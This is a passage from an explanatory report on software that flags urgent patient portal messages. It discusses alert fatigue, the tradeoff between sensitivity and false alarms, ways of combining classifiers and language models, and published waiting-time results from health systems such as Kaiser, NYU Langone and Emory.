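| 30–79 | 11.5 min | 5.3 min |
| 80 or more | 15.6 min | 8.5 min |

These are estimates from a statistical model. In the times recorded on the ward, the slowest responses were much slower after many needless alarms, but typical ones were not. After 80 or more needless alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the quietest group. But a quarter of responses took more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the quietest group.

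Alert fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would a heavy workload, because a child whose monitor keeps going off may also keep the nurse busy. The sample was too small for the researchers to separate the two explanations.

A larger study by the same group found that nurses respond to some alarms faster than others. It covered 551 hours of video and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. The typical response took 10.4 minutes. The response to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm took 1.2 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Nurses also took 15% longer with each hour of their shift. In the 2015 study, the text message sent to a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A message flag that quotes the sentence about the weak arm would give the nurse much more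 information, and might get a quick response even if most flags are false.

Other evidence suggests that the number of alarms matters little by itself. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff typically confirmed the most serious alarms within 11 seconds and less serious ones within 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took less than one second longer to confirm the most serious alarms and about 21 seconds longer to confirm the others. But the researchers could not tell true alarms from false ones, so their result does not show how staff respond when a smaller share of alarms are true.

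Monitors also go off far more often than a message triage system would. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites about 820 alarms per intensive care patient per day, whereas the example system flags 124 of 1,000 messages. In research cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had stress and sleep problems related to alarms. A clinic that pages a nurse a few times a day shouldn't expect effects on that scale.

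Pop-up alerts in electronic records are closer to message flags, because a clinician must read each one and decide what to do. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Doctors are right to dismiss irrelevant warnings, so high override rates don't prove alert fatigue, although this range is often quoted as proof of it.

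Ancker and colleagues studied why clinicians reject alerts, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician's likelihood of accepting any one of them fell by 30%. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

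The clinicians did not gradually tire of new reminders. The researchers followed six new reminders from launch and saw no steady decline in acceptance, although they cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own results suggest that crowded visits and repetition were the main problems, but these results come from comparing clinicians, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways.

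Message flags probably repeat less often, since most messages come from different patients. But a patient who writes every few days about the same long-standing chest pain gets flagged each time. Staff will soon expect this patient's messages to be harmless, but hiding the repeated flags is risky because the next message may describe a heart attack.

Alerts can also come at a bad time. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a chart for one specific purpose and getting an alert about something else, which was not a priority at that moment. A page about a portal message can likewise reach a nurse who is looking after another patient. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable devices. The effects were mainly negative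 in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately switched the alarms off.

Adding software to filter out false alarms can cause true ones to be missed. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, trained a model to recognise false heart-rhythm alarms from the last minute of monitor signals. It screened out 288 of 340 false alarms but also 65 of 158 true ones, far too many to withhold from nurses.

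### When a more sensitive model helps fewer patients

Alert fatigue can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose staff act promptly on 95% of flags when half of them are real, but on only 70% when one in ten is real. These rates are invented, with the drop to 70% chosen as a compromise between two experiments by Manzey and colleagues. When one in ten alarms was real, people ignored most alarms in the first experiment and checked nearly all of them in the second. The table compares two models on enough messages to include 100 urgent ones.

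| | Cautious model | Sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages flagged, of 100 | 80 | 95 |
| False alarms | 80 | 855 |
| Share of flags that are real | 50% | 10% |
| Share of flags that staff act on promptly | 95% | 70% |
| Urgent messages handled promptly | 76 | 66 or 67 |

The sensitive model finds 15 more urgent messages than the cautious model, but about ten fewer get prompt attention. Staff would have to act promptly on at least 80% of its flags for it to match the cautious model. At the sensitive model's response rate, even flagging all 100 urgent messages would lead to only 70 prompt responses. A model whose flags are correct half the time could match that with a sensitivity of 74%.

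Urgent messages that staff don't act on promptly stay in the queue, so staff may still read some of them in time. If they read 40% of them in time, the totals become about 86 for the cautious model and 80 for the sensitive one. The gap shrinks, but the cautious model still has the higher total.

The example assumes that staff skip flags at random. If they glance at each flag and skip only those that look harmless, they will act on more of the real ones, as the nurses did with lethal heart rhythms. Staff could then act on more urgent messages with the sensitive model than with the other one. A clinic can check how its staff respond by recording how long they take to act on each flag that proves urgent, and seeing whether that time grows after the clinic lowers the threshold. Measuring sensitivity on stored messages can't show this, because no staff are responding to the flags.

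### Patients told to seek care they don't need

A symptom tool in Finland is an older example of heavy over-triage. In *Diagnostic Performance, Triage Safety, and Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System* (Määttä, Lindell and colleagues, 2023), 248 patients at a university hospital's emergency department described their symptoms to Klinik Access, a tool already in use at more than 400 clinics and dental practices. Several of the researchers worked for the tool's maker. Two physicians then rated the same patients from the triage nurse's notes, without seeing the tool's answers. On average, the tool recognised 85% of the urgent cases but only 19% of the non-urgent ones.

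The first physician rated 61 patients non-urgent. The tool rated 48 of them urgent, including 14 as emergencies. Its urgent ratings still matched the physician's 77% of the time, but only because the physician rated 75% of all the patients urgent. In an inbox where 3% of messages are urgent, only 3.1% of the messages flagged by a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would be urgent, so a flagged message would be barely more likely to be urgent than one picked at random.

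The labels are partly to blame, because when one physician rated a case non-urgent, the other agreed only 35% of the time on average. The study also excluded people who came by ambulance or needed immediate care, so it provides little evidence about the most obvious emergencies.

Newer chatbots needlessly send far fewer people to hospital. In Cai and colleagues' urology test, at most 4% of each chatbot's answers about non-emergencies recommended going to hospital. The more common error was to recommend an appointment to people who could have stayed at home. The cases were invented, and half were emergencies. If instead only ten of 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about symptoms have an emergency, wrongly sending 4% of the others to hospital produces about 40 needless visits for at most ten necessary ones.

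If each visit costs $1,500 (an invented price), those 40 visits cost $60,000, or $6,000 for each of the ten emergencies. That is a good price if the visits prevent strokes, but a high one if the ten patients would have gone to hospital anyway. Likewise, a needless visit counts against the chatbot only if the person would otherwise have stayed at home. In the United States, patients may have to pay much of the bill, depending on their insurance. A visit can also mean hours of waiting, lost wages, a frightening night for the family, and tests that find harmless abnormalities, which then need more tests.

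False alarms also crowd emergency departments, so other patients wait longer. The waiting-time formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. In a department that is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four times the length of a treatment. If 5% more patients arrive, the department is busy 84% of the time and the average wait rises by 31%. Real emergency departments have many staff, and they treat the sickest first, so most of the extra waiting falls on people with minor problems, but some falls on people whose emergency the triage nurse has not yet recognised.

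Advice to go to hospital can be right even when the visit proves unnecessary. If one in ten people with a message like the one about the weak arm is having a stroke, all ten should go, and nine will learn that they could have stayed at home. But each of the nine may be slower to go the next time. Participants in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, who like these patients had no way to check an alarm, came to ignore most alarms when few were true.

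A chatbot can sometimes tell people how to check whether they need urgent care. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, several models told the man with type 1 diabetes to measure his glucose and ketones. Such advice spares some people a needless trip if the home test is reliable and they are well enough to do it. It would be dangerous for a suspected stroke, because no home test can rule one out and checking delays treatment.

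## Combining models: ensembles and staged classifiers

A clinic whose model misses too many urgent messages can lower the model's threshold, or it can add a second model and combine the two outputs. An ensemble is a group of models that together produce one decision. In a staged (or hierarchical) model, the classifiers form a chain, and each one selects the messages that go to the next. Both designs can reduce errors, but how much depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

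### Ways to combine outputs

Averaging is the simplest way to combine models that give probabilities. Suppose three models give the message about the refill and the weak arm a 10%, 1% and 1% chance of being urgent. The average is 4%, so with a 2% threshold the ensemble flags the message.

In majority voting, each model applies the threshold separately and the ensemble uses the most common label. Only one of the three models scores the arm message above 2%, so the ensemble leaves it unflagged. Voting ignores how high that one score was, but it also works with LLMs that return only a label.

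Stacking trains a further model, often a logistic regression, on the outputs of the others. This final model might treat an estimate of 10% from one model as a stronger warning than 40% from another. Developers have to train it on messages left out of the first models' training, because models look unrealistically accurate on their own training messages. The final model also needs enough urgent examples, and if 3% of messages are urgent, a set of 700 contains only about 21.

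Two cruder rules are to flag a message if either model flags it, or only if both do. Suppose two models each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one model doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. Under the "either" rule, both models must miss an urgent message for it to go unflagged, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so sensitivity rises to 99%. Specificity falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, because both models must correctly classify a routine message for it to stay unflagged. The "both" rule gives 81% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

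The table applies the rules to the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 30 of them urgent.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught, of 30 | False alarms, of 970 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90% | 90% | 27 | 97 | 22% |
| Either of two | 99% | 81% | 30 | 184 | 14% |
| Both of two | 81% | 99% | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 97% | 29 | 27 | 52% |

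The "either" and "both" rules trade one kind of error for the other. Majority voting among three models reduces both kinds, because a wrong decision requires at least two of the models to misclassify the same message. This improvement depends on the models' errors being independent.

### Shared blind spots

Models that read the same messages tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose 5% of urgent messages are so short or oddly worded that every model misses them, and each model independently misses another 5%. Each model then has 90% sensitivity. Flagging a message when either of two models flags it would catch 94.7% of urgent messages, compared with 99% if all their misses were independent. Adding more models could never raise sensitivity above 95%.

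Averaging has a similar limit. If *m* models have equally variable errors and the correlation between any two models' errors is *r*, then

variance of the average's error = variance of one model's error × [r + (1 − r) / m].

With a correlation of 0.6, averaging two models reduces the variance by 20%, and averaging ten reduces it by 36%. The reduction can't exceed 40%, however many models are averaged.

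Voting over several runs of a single LLM removes random slips but reinforces consistent mistakes. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in only 4 of 32 answers about the man with the asthma attack. If each answer independently had that 12.5% chance of being right, a majority vote over three answers would be right about 4% of the time. For ketoacidosis, where 27 of 32 answers were right, the same vote would raise the success rate from 84% to 93%.

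Different algorithms trained on the same data can also make similar predictions. Chen, Zhang-James and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death following a visit*, combined four machine learning methods to predict suicidal behaviour from registry data, but the combination did only slightly better than each method alone.

Zhou and Li's published comparisons make it possible to measure how often models err on the same patients' questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the wrong one of four labels to 158 of the 300 questions and Llama 3.1 8B to 148. If their errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong on about 78 questions, but both were wrong on 110. For the six pairs among the four strongest LLMs, joint errors were 40% to 55% more common than expected from independent errors. When one of those LLMs was paired with BioBERT, the excess was only 15% to 24%.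 BioBERT was weaker, but its mistakes overlapped less with those of the LLMs because it had learned the task differently.

Some of these shared errors may be disagreements with the people who wrote the labels rather than mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the questions as more urgent than the two human reviewers did, and other LLMs may tend to do the same.

### Two models in a cancer registry

A Canadian study tested the "either" rule on a larger scale, using pathologists' reports instead of patients' messages. Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) wanted software to find cancers for the registry of Newfoundland and Labrador (*Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions*). They used GatorTron, a language model trained on clinical text, and BCCRTron, a version of GatorTron trained further on about 1.1 million pathology reports from British Columbia.

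The researchers deliberately gave BCCRTron mainly each report's checklist-style summary and GatorTron mainly the free-text diagnosis. The system labelled a report as cancer if either model did.

The first test set had 20,777 reports, of which about 4,360 were cancers. GatorTron missed 48 cancers, BCCRTron missed 54 and the combination missed 24. Halving the misses is useful, but if the models' errors had been independent, the multiplication rule would have predicted fewer than one cancer missed by both. The errors may overlap partly because the models have a common origin. Mistakes in the reference standard may also contribute, since a report that registry staff wrongly labelled as cancer would count as a miss for both models.

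The combination found more cancers than BCCRTron but had lower precision, at 88% compared with 91%. That works out to about 165 more false alarms for 30 more cancers, or five to six false alarms per additional cancer. Because the published precision figures are rounded, the true number could be between about four and seven.

### Is agreement a sign of being right?

Zhou and Li tested another use for a second model, in which the system accepted a label if two LLMs agreed on it and otherwise sent the question to a person. The table shows the results for the five pairs they tried. Qwen3-8B appears with two different prompts.

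| Pair | Sent to a person, of 300 | Agreed labels that were right | Right when both chose self-care | Right when both chose urgent review | Right when both chose emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 97 of 172 | 50 of 53 | 17 of 66 | 10 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B | 117 | 104 of 183 | 46 of 47 | 15 of 57 | 10 of 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, 4 examples | 108 | 115 of 192 | 66 of 72 | 14 of 59 | 9 of 20 |
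| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-8B, 4 examples | 105 | 105 of 195 | 49 of 52 | 16 of 65 | 13 of 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, 12 examples | 96 | 120 of 204 | 68 of 75 | 17 of 63 | 9 of 19 |

The pairs of models sent 32% to 43% of the questions to a person, yet only 54% to 60% of the labels they agreed on were right. Llama alone was right on 51% of all the questions. When two models agreed that a question needed review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

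Most of those wrong "urgent review" labels were false alarms, but some were given to emergencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama both recognised 10 of the 26 emergencies, and both labelled another eight "urgent review", one level too low. The agreement rule would have accepted these eight labels without a human check. The remaining eight emergencies would have gone to a person because the models disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own labelled nine emergencies too low, so having a person read 117 questions would have reduced that number by one.

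Zhou and Li also calculated how well each pair of models would do if the human reviewer always gave the right label, which they call an upper limit. GPT-4o-mini and Llama did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.708, compared with 0.464 for Llama alone. Much of this improvement comes from the reviewer, because this pair disagreed most often and so the most questions, 128, went to the reviewer. The number of right labels rises from Llama's 152 to 225, but sending 128 randomly chosen questions to the same reviewer and keeping Llama's labels for the rest would give about 215. Disagreement therefore identified the difficult questions only slightly better than chance.

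When models agreed on self-care, they were right far more often, 91% to 98% of the time. Zhou and Li suggest that systems might accept these labels automatically if staff audit them. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama, that would remove 47 of the 300 questions from manual review, one of them wrongly labelled. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate reaches about 11%. A clinic would also need to know how serious the errors were, because labelling an infection as self-care is a much bigger problem than giving that label to a question that needs a routine appointment.

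Newer, stronger models would agree on more right answers, but their remaining errors wouldn't necessarily overlap less.

### A fusion model for portal messages

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic uncovering of patient primary concerns in portal messages*, used disagreement between models differently, by passing the disputed messages to another model. The study used 2,239 messages that patients sent to Mayo Clinic in late 2018. The labels described each message's main subject (active symptoms, prescriptions, logistics or anything else), not its urgency.

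The researchers fine-tuned nine BERT-type models and picked three that had been pretrained on different kinds of text: RoBERTa on general text, BioBERT on biomedical papers and BERTweet on tweets. If all three gave a message the same label, the system used that label. Otherwise, a small convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns in its input, assigned a label based on the vectors the three models had produced for the message. This resembles stacking, except that the final model receives the full vectors instead of a few scores.

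| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 73.5% | 0.692 |
| RoBERTa | 74.7% | 0.709 |
| Majority vote of three two-model fusions | 77.3% | 0.735 |
| Fusion of all three models | 77.7% | 0.744 |

These are averages over repeated tests on different parts of the data, and the fusion's accuracy varied by about 2.7 percentage points between tests. Its three-point lead over RoBERTa is probably real, because all six fusion models beat the single models they were built from. Its 0.4-point lead over the voting method is too small to matter. A simple vote of the three original models did worse than the vote of the fusions.

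Active symptoms, the class most relevant to urgent messages, made up 991 of the 2,239 messages. RoBERTa recognised 85.9% of them and the fusion model 87.4%, a difference of about 15 messages. The fusion model improved most on logistics messages, where a miss usually does little harm.

The fusion step cannot correct a mistake that all three models make. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who describes missing eyelashes and flaky skin on one eyelid, mentions a confirmation email for next week's appointment, and asks how to get relief. The message is about symptoms, but all three models labelled it logistical, so the fusion network never processed it. The woman with the weak arm also mentioned a warning sign in the middle of routine business.

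Better models might not raise these scores very far. Ren and colleagues' human labellers matched each other's labels with an F1 of only 0.77.

### Filters in a row

In a staged model, an urgent message is caught only if every stage passes it on. If two stages each pass on 95% of urgent messages and their errors are independent, together they catch 0.95 × 0.95 = 90%. Three such stages catch 86%. To catch 95% overall, each stage has to pass on 97.5% in a two-stage model and 98.3% in a three-stage model. The calculation is the same as for the "both" rule, and staging reduces false alarms for the same reason, since a non-urgent message also has to get through every stage to cause one.

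A chain misses fewer urgent messages than this multiplication suggests when its stages tend to miss the same ones. If the second stage would miss only messages that the first has already removed, the chain still catches 95%. It can never catch more than its weakest stage would catch alone.

Developers build chains mainly to reduce computation. If the first model needs little computation and has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, it passes on about 222 of the 1,000 messages in the example. A second model that needs more computation, with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, then processes less than a quarter of the messages. The chain catches 27 of the 30 urgent messages and raises 19 false alarms. The second model alone would catch 28 or 29 but raise 97 false alarms. Missing one or two more urgent messages to avoid 78 false alarms may be acceptable for a clinic that pages nurses, but it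 could be dangerous for a chatbot if no human reads the messages.

A chain that sorts messages by subject first is riskier. It might send only "active symptoms" messages to the urgency model and put refill requests straight into the pharmacy queue. A first stage as good as Ren and colleagues' fusion model would pass on 87.4% of symptom messages. If urgent messages were as easy to recognise as other symptom messages, the chain would catch at most 87.4% of them, even with a perfect urgency model. It would probably miss the arm message, which opens with a refill request. Running the urgency model on every message avoids this loss.

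The Canadian registry system also has two stages. The first separates cancer reports from other reports, and the second picks out the cancers that the registry has to record. Simkin and colleagues applied the "either" rule at both stages. In the second, GatorTron missed 54 of about 3,530 recordable cancers, BCCRTron missed 46 and the combination missed 33. The combination's recall was about 99.4% in the first stage and 99.1% in the second. Simkin and colleagues report the stages separately, but multiplying the two figures gives about 98.5% for the whole system, or about 15 missed cancers in every 1,000. Using BCCRTron alone at both stages would miss about 25. The "either" rule reduces these losses but causes more false alarms.

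### Rules that can only raise urgency

A list of emergency phrases can act as a safety net if it can raise a message's urgency but never lower it. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes this design in a triage system for patients in Rwanda who write in Kinyarwanda. The phrase rules run before the classifier, and the system labels any message with a listed term critical, whatever the classifier outputs. The database also rejects any record in which a rule has lowered the urgency.

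This is the "either" rule with a phrase list as one of the two models. Unlike a filter, it can't make the system miss an urgent message that the other model caught. A rule that lowers urgency acts as a filter. One example is Zhou and Li's list of words about the past, which lowered the arm message's priority.

A keyword safety net helps only with messages that contain the phrases on its list. In Basu and colleagues' test, adding the keyword rules to GPT-5.5 would have raised the number of hazards found from 53 to at most 63 out of 165. KinyaMed's own list is still empty because no clinician has approved any terms for it.

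KinyaMed's queue also puts messages that the classifier can't label, or labels with little confidence, after critical messages but before urgent and routine ones. Bayizere's reason is that a lack of information about a message is not evidence that the patient is safe.

Suppose 100 messages include 5 critical, 15 urgent, 60 routine and 20 that the classifier can't label, and a nurse spends four minutes on each. In KinyaMed's order, the nurse reaches the first unlabelled message after 20 minutes, rather than the 5 hours and 20 minutes it would take if unlabelled messages came last. But each urgent message waits 80 minutes longer. This order makes sense if the classifier rarely fails, or if the messages it fails on are often serious. If it fails on half the inbox, urgent messages wait much longer.

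When the classifier is missing or takes too long, KinyaMed returns an error with instructions for staff to triage by hand. An earlier version fell back on keyword matching, and Bayizere found that this fallback sent most critical cases to the routine queue. It was worse than an error message because staff had no reason to check patients whom the system seemed to have triaged already.

Bayizere also proposes running the classifier twice, once on the original message and once on a copy with changed capitals and punctuation, and calling in a person if the two labels differ. In a small test on 200 inputs built from nine sentences, changing the capitals altered the label 31.5% of the time and a single typing error altered it 21% of the time. The check would miss wrong labels that stay the same in both runs. For example, Bayizere once loaded the classifier without its tokenizer, the component that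 splits text into units the model can process. The classifier could not process the messages' text but still returned normal-looking probabilities, and both runs would have given the same label.

Bayizere has not built this double check, and nobody has used KinyaMed with patients. The system shows how a careful developer might arrange these parts, but it provides no evidence of how many urgent messages they would catch.

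### Older evidence for combined models

Simple and combined models tied in the best-known early contest in this field. In 2016, CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, asked teams to sort posts from ReachOut, an Australian support forum for young people, into four levels labelled green, amber, red and crisis. Moderators needed to see crisis posts at once. Teams had 947 labelled posts for training.

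Three teams shared the top score, a macro-F1 of 0.42 over the three levels above green. One used an ensemble and another used stacking. The third used a single support vector machine, a standard classifier meant only as a baseline for a more elaborate system that didn't work. Only one of the 241 test posts was a crisis post, yet the crisis level counted for a third of the score, so the contest was a poor test of how well systems find emergencies. The organisers ran a second contest on ReachOut posts in 2017.

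Goncharok and colleagues cite four other papers as successes: Zhang (2020) for a fine-tuned BERT model, Yang (2019) for a hierarchical model, Klein (2020) for ensembles that missed fewer cases of suicidal thinking, and Jiang (2021) for a hybrid of two kinds of neural network. Searches did not find the Zhang, Yang or Klein papers. The page numbers given for Zhang begin in the middle of an unrelated paper, Amplayo and Lapata (2020), *Unsupervised Opinion Summarization with Noising and Denoising*. Yang's title is not among the regular or student papers in dblp's conference listing, *AMIA 2019* (2019). The reference for Jiang has no article number, and Goncharok and colleagues quote no figures from it. These citations therefore add no evidence for combining models.

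Si, Wang and colleagues (2020) worked on the same task as the missing Zhang paper. In *BERT-based Attention Model for Message Triage*, they used a modified BioBERT to sort portal messages into non-urgent, medium and urgent. They had few labelled messages, so they compressed the model into smaller versions that were less likely to memorise the training examples. A team with similarly few labelled messages may gain more from a smaller model than from several large ones.

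### Compared with lowering the threshold

The "either" rule always catches at least as many urgent messages as one of its models alone, because it flags more messages. Lowering a single model's threshold has the same effect and takes no extra computation. A fair comparison of the two methods holds the number of false alarms equal.

The next table shows this comparison for two models, each with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It assumes that each model's scores for urgent and for routine messages follow bell curves of equal width.

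| Errors that the two models share | "Either" rule: urgent messages caught | False alarm rate | One model at the same false alarm rate: urgent messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 19% | 95.4% |
| Half of misses, half of false alarms | 95.0% | 15% | 93.7% |
| Half of misses, no false alarms | 95.0% | 19% | 95.4% |
| Four-fifths of misses, half of false alarms | 92.0% | 15% | 93.7% |

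A second model is worth adding if the two models rarely miss the same urgent messages. If they miss the same ones but raise different false alarms, adding it does harm, because the clinic has to handle both sets of false alarms and catches few extra urgent messages.

Averaging two models' scores works better than the "either" rule when both models give usable probabilities, because it keeps information in the scores that the "either" rule discards. Under the same assumptions, averaging the scores of two independent models catches 99% of urgent messages with a false alarm rate of 10%, about half the "either" rule's rate when it catches the same share.

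Neither Simkin and colleagues nor Zhou and Li compared combining models with lowering one model's threshold, but their published figures allow rough estimates. In the registry's first stage, the "either" rule missed 24 cancers. If BCCRTron's scores followed bell curves, lowering its threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the "either" rule would have reduced its misses from 54 to between 32 and 42. Combining the models seems to have been better here, probably because they use different parts of each report.

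Zhou and Li's LLMs produced labels without probabilities, so there was no threshold to lower. A clinic could still flag more messages as emergencies by including those labelled "urgent review". The table compares this approach with adding a second model to Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Rule for flagging an emergency | Emergencies caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 274 | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
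| Claude Haiku 4.5 says emergency | 17 | 18 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 or Llama 3.1 8B does | 18 | 31 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen3-8B does | 19 | 34 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 says emergency or urgent review | 26 | 95 to 101 | About 9 |

Adding Qwen3-8B produced about as many false alarms per extra emergency caught as lowering Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff, and adding Llama produced more. These ratios are very uncertain because they rest on only one or two extra catches, but they show no advantage from having a second LLM read the same text. Lowering the cutoff was the only one of these changes that caught every emergency.

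A clinic that already has one good model should therefore try lowering its threshold first. Adding a second model is more promising if it uses information the first lacks. For example, the first might read only the message while the second uses the patient's record, which is where the arm patient's atrial fibrillation appears. To compare one model with two, the clinic can test both arrangements on its own past messages, adjust them to give the same number of false alarms, and count the urgent messages each one catches. It will need a lot of labelled messages, because with only 60 urgent ones, as in the epilepsy study, the difference between 95% and 97% sensitivity is about one message.

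## What happened when clinics used these tools

Several American health systems have added urgency classifiers to their patient portals, and some have published results. Most of the results are about how long staff took to open or answer messages with and without the software. Far less has been published about the urgent messages the software missed.

### How much sooner staff read messages

The largest of the studies that measured waiting times comes from the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's members in that region. In March 2023 the group switched on a Smart Messaging Tool it had built, which labels messages by topic and flags the most urgent ones. Under the older system, patients rated the urgency of their own messages. The group's researchers compared the two systems using more than 3 million messages from over a million patients. According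 to TechTarget, the tool was 81% accurate, compared with 44% for the patients' ratings. Both figures cover all messages, not just the urgent ones, which are rare. The designers had chosen to accept more false alarms on urgent messages.

NYU Langone Health trained a BERT-type model on more than 40,000 messages. It then added a sortable column to its nurses' inbox to mark messages likely to be urgent. The hospital tried the column with a small group before giving it to everyone.

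At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, Anderson and colleagues tested software that labelled each message as urgent, clinician, refill, schedule or form, and also sent it to the matching staff. For two weeks in September 2022, they compared 469 conversations that the software had routed with 402 that it had not. Switchboard MD, an AI company, paid for the study. One researcher worked for the company and two were its consultants. The journal NEJM AI published the results, which 2 Minute Medicine summarises.

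| Health system | Time measured | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California Permanente | Until a clinician read an urgent message | 22 hours | 5 hours |
| NYU Langone | Until a nurse read an urgent message sent outside business hours | 66 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Emory | Until staff first read, forwarded or answered any message | 72 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Emory | Until the conversation ended | 26.7 hours | 4.2 hours |

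The NYU Langone and Emory figures are medians. The Emory differences are unlikely to be due to chance, and the 95% interval for the time saved per conversation is 18 to 36 hours. Emory staff also handled a typical conversation three times instead of five.

Accounts of the Southern California result differ on what the researchers timed. TechTarget says the time to respond to patients fell from 22 to 5 hours. *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top*, from Kaiser's own medical organisation, the Permanente Federation, describes those figures as the time until clinicians received and read the message. If the second account is right, patients waited longer than five hours for an answer.

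Khang Nguyen, a physician executive at the group, gives an example of the tool's value: if a patient writes that she feels weak and can't move her arm, the software pulls her message to the top. Five hours would still usually be too late for the clot-dissolving drug, though some flagged messages are read much sooner than the typical one. NYU Langone's 22 minutes would leave her time to reach a hospital. Nguyen also says the group has found no financial return and hopes to see the benefit in patients' health, such as fewer major strokes.

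The five-hour figure may also leave out urgent messages the tool missed. Suppose the tool flags 80% of urgent messages (an invented figure), clinicians read those after five hours on average, and the rest wait 22 hours as before. The average for all urgent messages would then be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 22 = 8.4 hours, still much less than 22.

### What else could have shortened the waits

Southern California Permanente also had a Centralized Messaging Hub, where clinicians handle many kinds of patient messages. TechTarget credits the hub and software together with helping the group cope with record message volumes. A comparison of waits before and after the group adopted the software therefore includes the effect of any staffing changes.

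Extra staff alone can greatly shorten waits. Suppose a message pool works like one person who spends four minutes on each message and is busy 95% of the time. By the waiting-time formula used earlier for radiologists, the average wait is 76 minutes. If new staff make the pool 20% faster, the average wait falls to about 13 minutes. That is an 83% cut with no change in the order of the messages, compared with the 77% cut in Southern California.

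A clinic can separate the effect of reordering its inbox from the effect of other changes by also timing its routine messages. Reordering doesn't change the average wait across all messages, as long as urgent and routine messages take equally long to handle. If the software flags 7.6% of messages and cuts their wait by 17 hours, the other messages should wait about 1.4 hours longer. If they wait less than before, something other than the reordering has helped. A stronger test is to introduce the software at different clinics in a random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting for it.

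Anderson and colleagues avoided one of these problems by taking both groups from the same two weeks. But they did not assign messages at random. The routed messages belonged to doctors who had volunteered, and volunteers may run better organised inboxes. In an earlier version of the study, they also removed outliers before comparing the groups. If the software sent an urgent message to the wrong staff and it sat there for days, that message could have been excluded from the results as an outlier.

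The Emory software was designed to send a message to a general nurse pool when the model had little confidence in its label, but this never happened during the study. The model was 97.8% accurate, which would mean about ten wrong labels in 469 conversations, and the safeguard probably caught none of them. Recall was at least 95% in every class, including urgent messages. However, if 3% of the conversations were urgent, the recall figure for that class was based on only about 14 conversations.

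NYU Langone's figures are medians, which may not reflect the longest delays. Before the change, half of the urgent messages sent outside working hours were read within 66 minutes, but some waited until the next working day. The median could fall to 22 minutes even if the slowest tenth, which are the messages most likely to end in harm, waited as long as before.

### From faster reading to better health

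The closest evidence to a health outcome comes from a narrower tool, a model that recognised, with 94% accuracy, messages from patients reporting a positive COVID-19 test (Emory University, 2023). The study covered 3,048 such messages. Patients who got faster replies were more likely to be prescribed antiviral drugs within the five days when treatment can start.

Starting antivirals by the fifth day is a good outcome to measure because a slow reply can make a patient miss that deadline. But the study compared patients who got fast replies with patients who got slow ones, whether or not the software caused the difference. Staff may have answered older and sicker patients first, and those patients are also the most likely to get antivirals. Part of the link between fast replies and treatment is also automatic, since a patient who hears back on the sixth day can't start treatment by the fifth.

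Measuring harm directly requires many messages. Suppose delay seriously harms 2% of patients who send urgent messages, and the software reduces this to 1%. A trial would need about 2,300 urgent messages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 3% of messages are urgent, that means about 77,000 messages per group. A single practice would need years to collect them. A large medical group receiving messages at the rate in the Southern California study would need about five weeks, plus the time to find out what happened to the patients.

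### Two systems that reported flags but no waiting times

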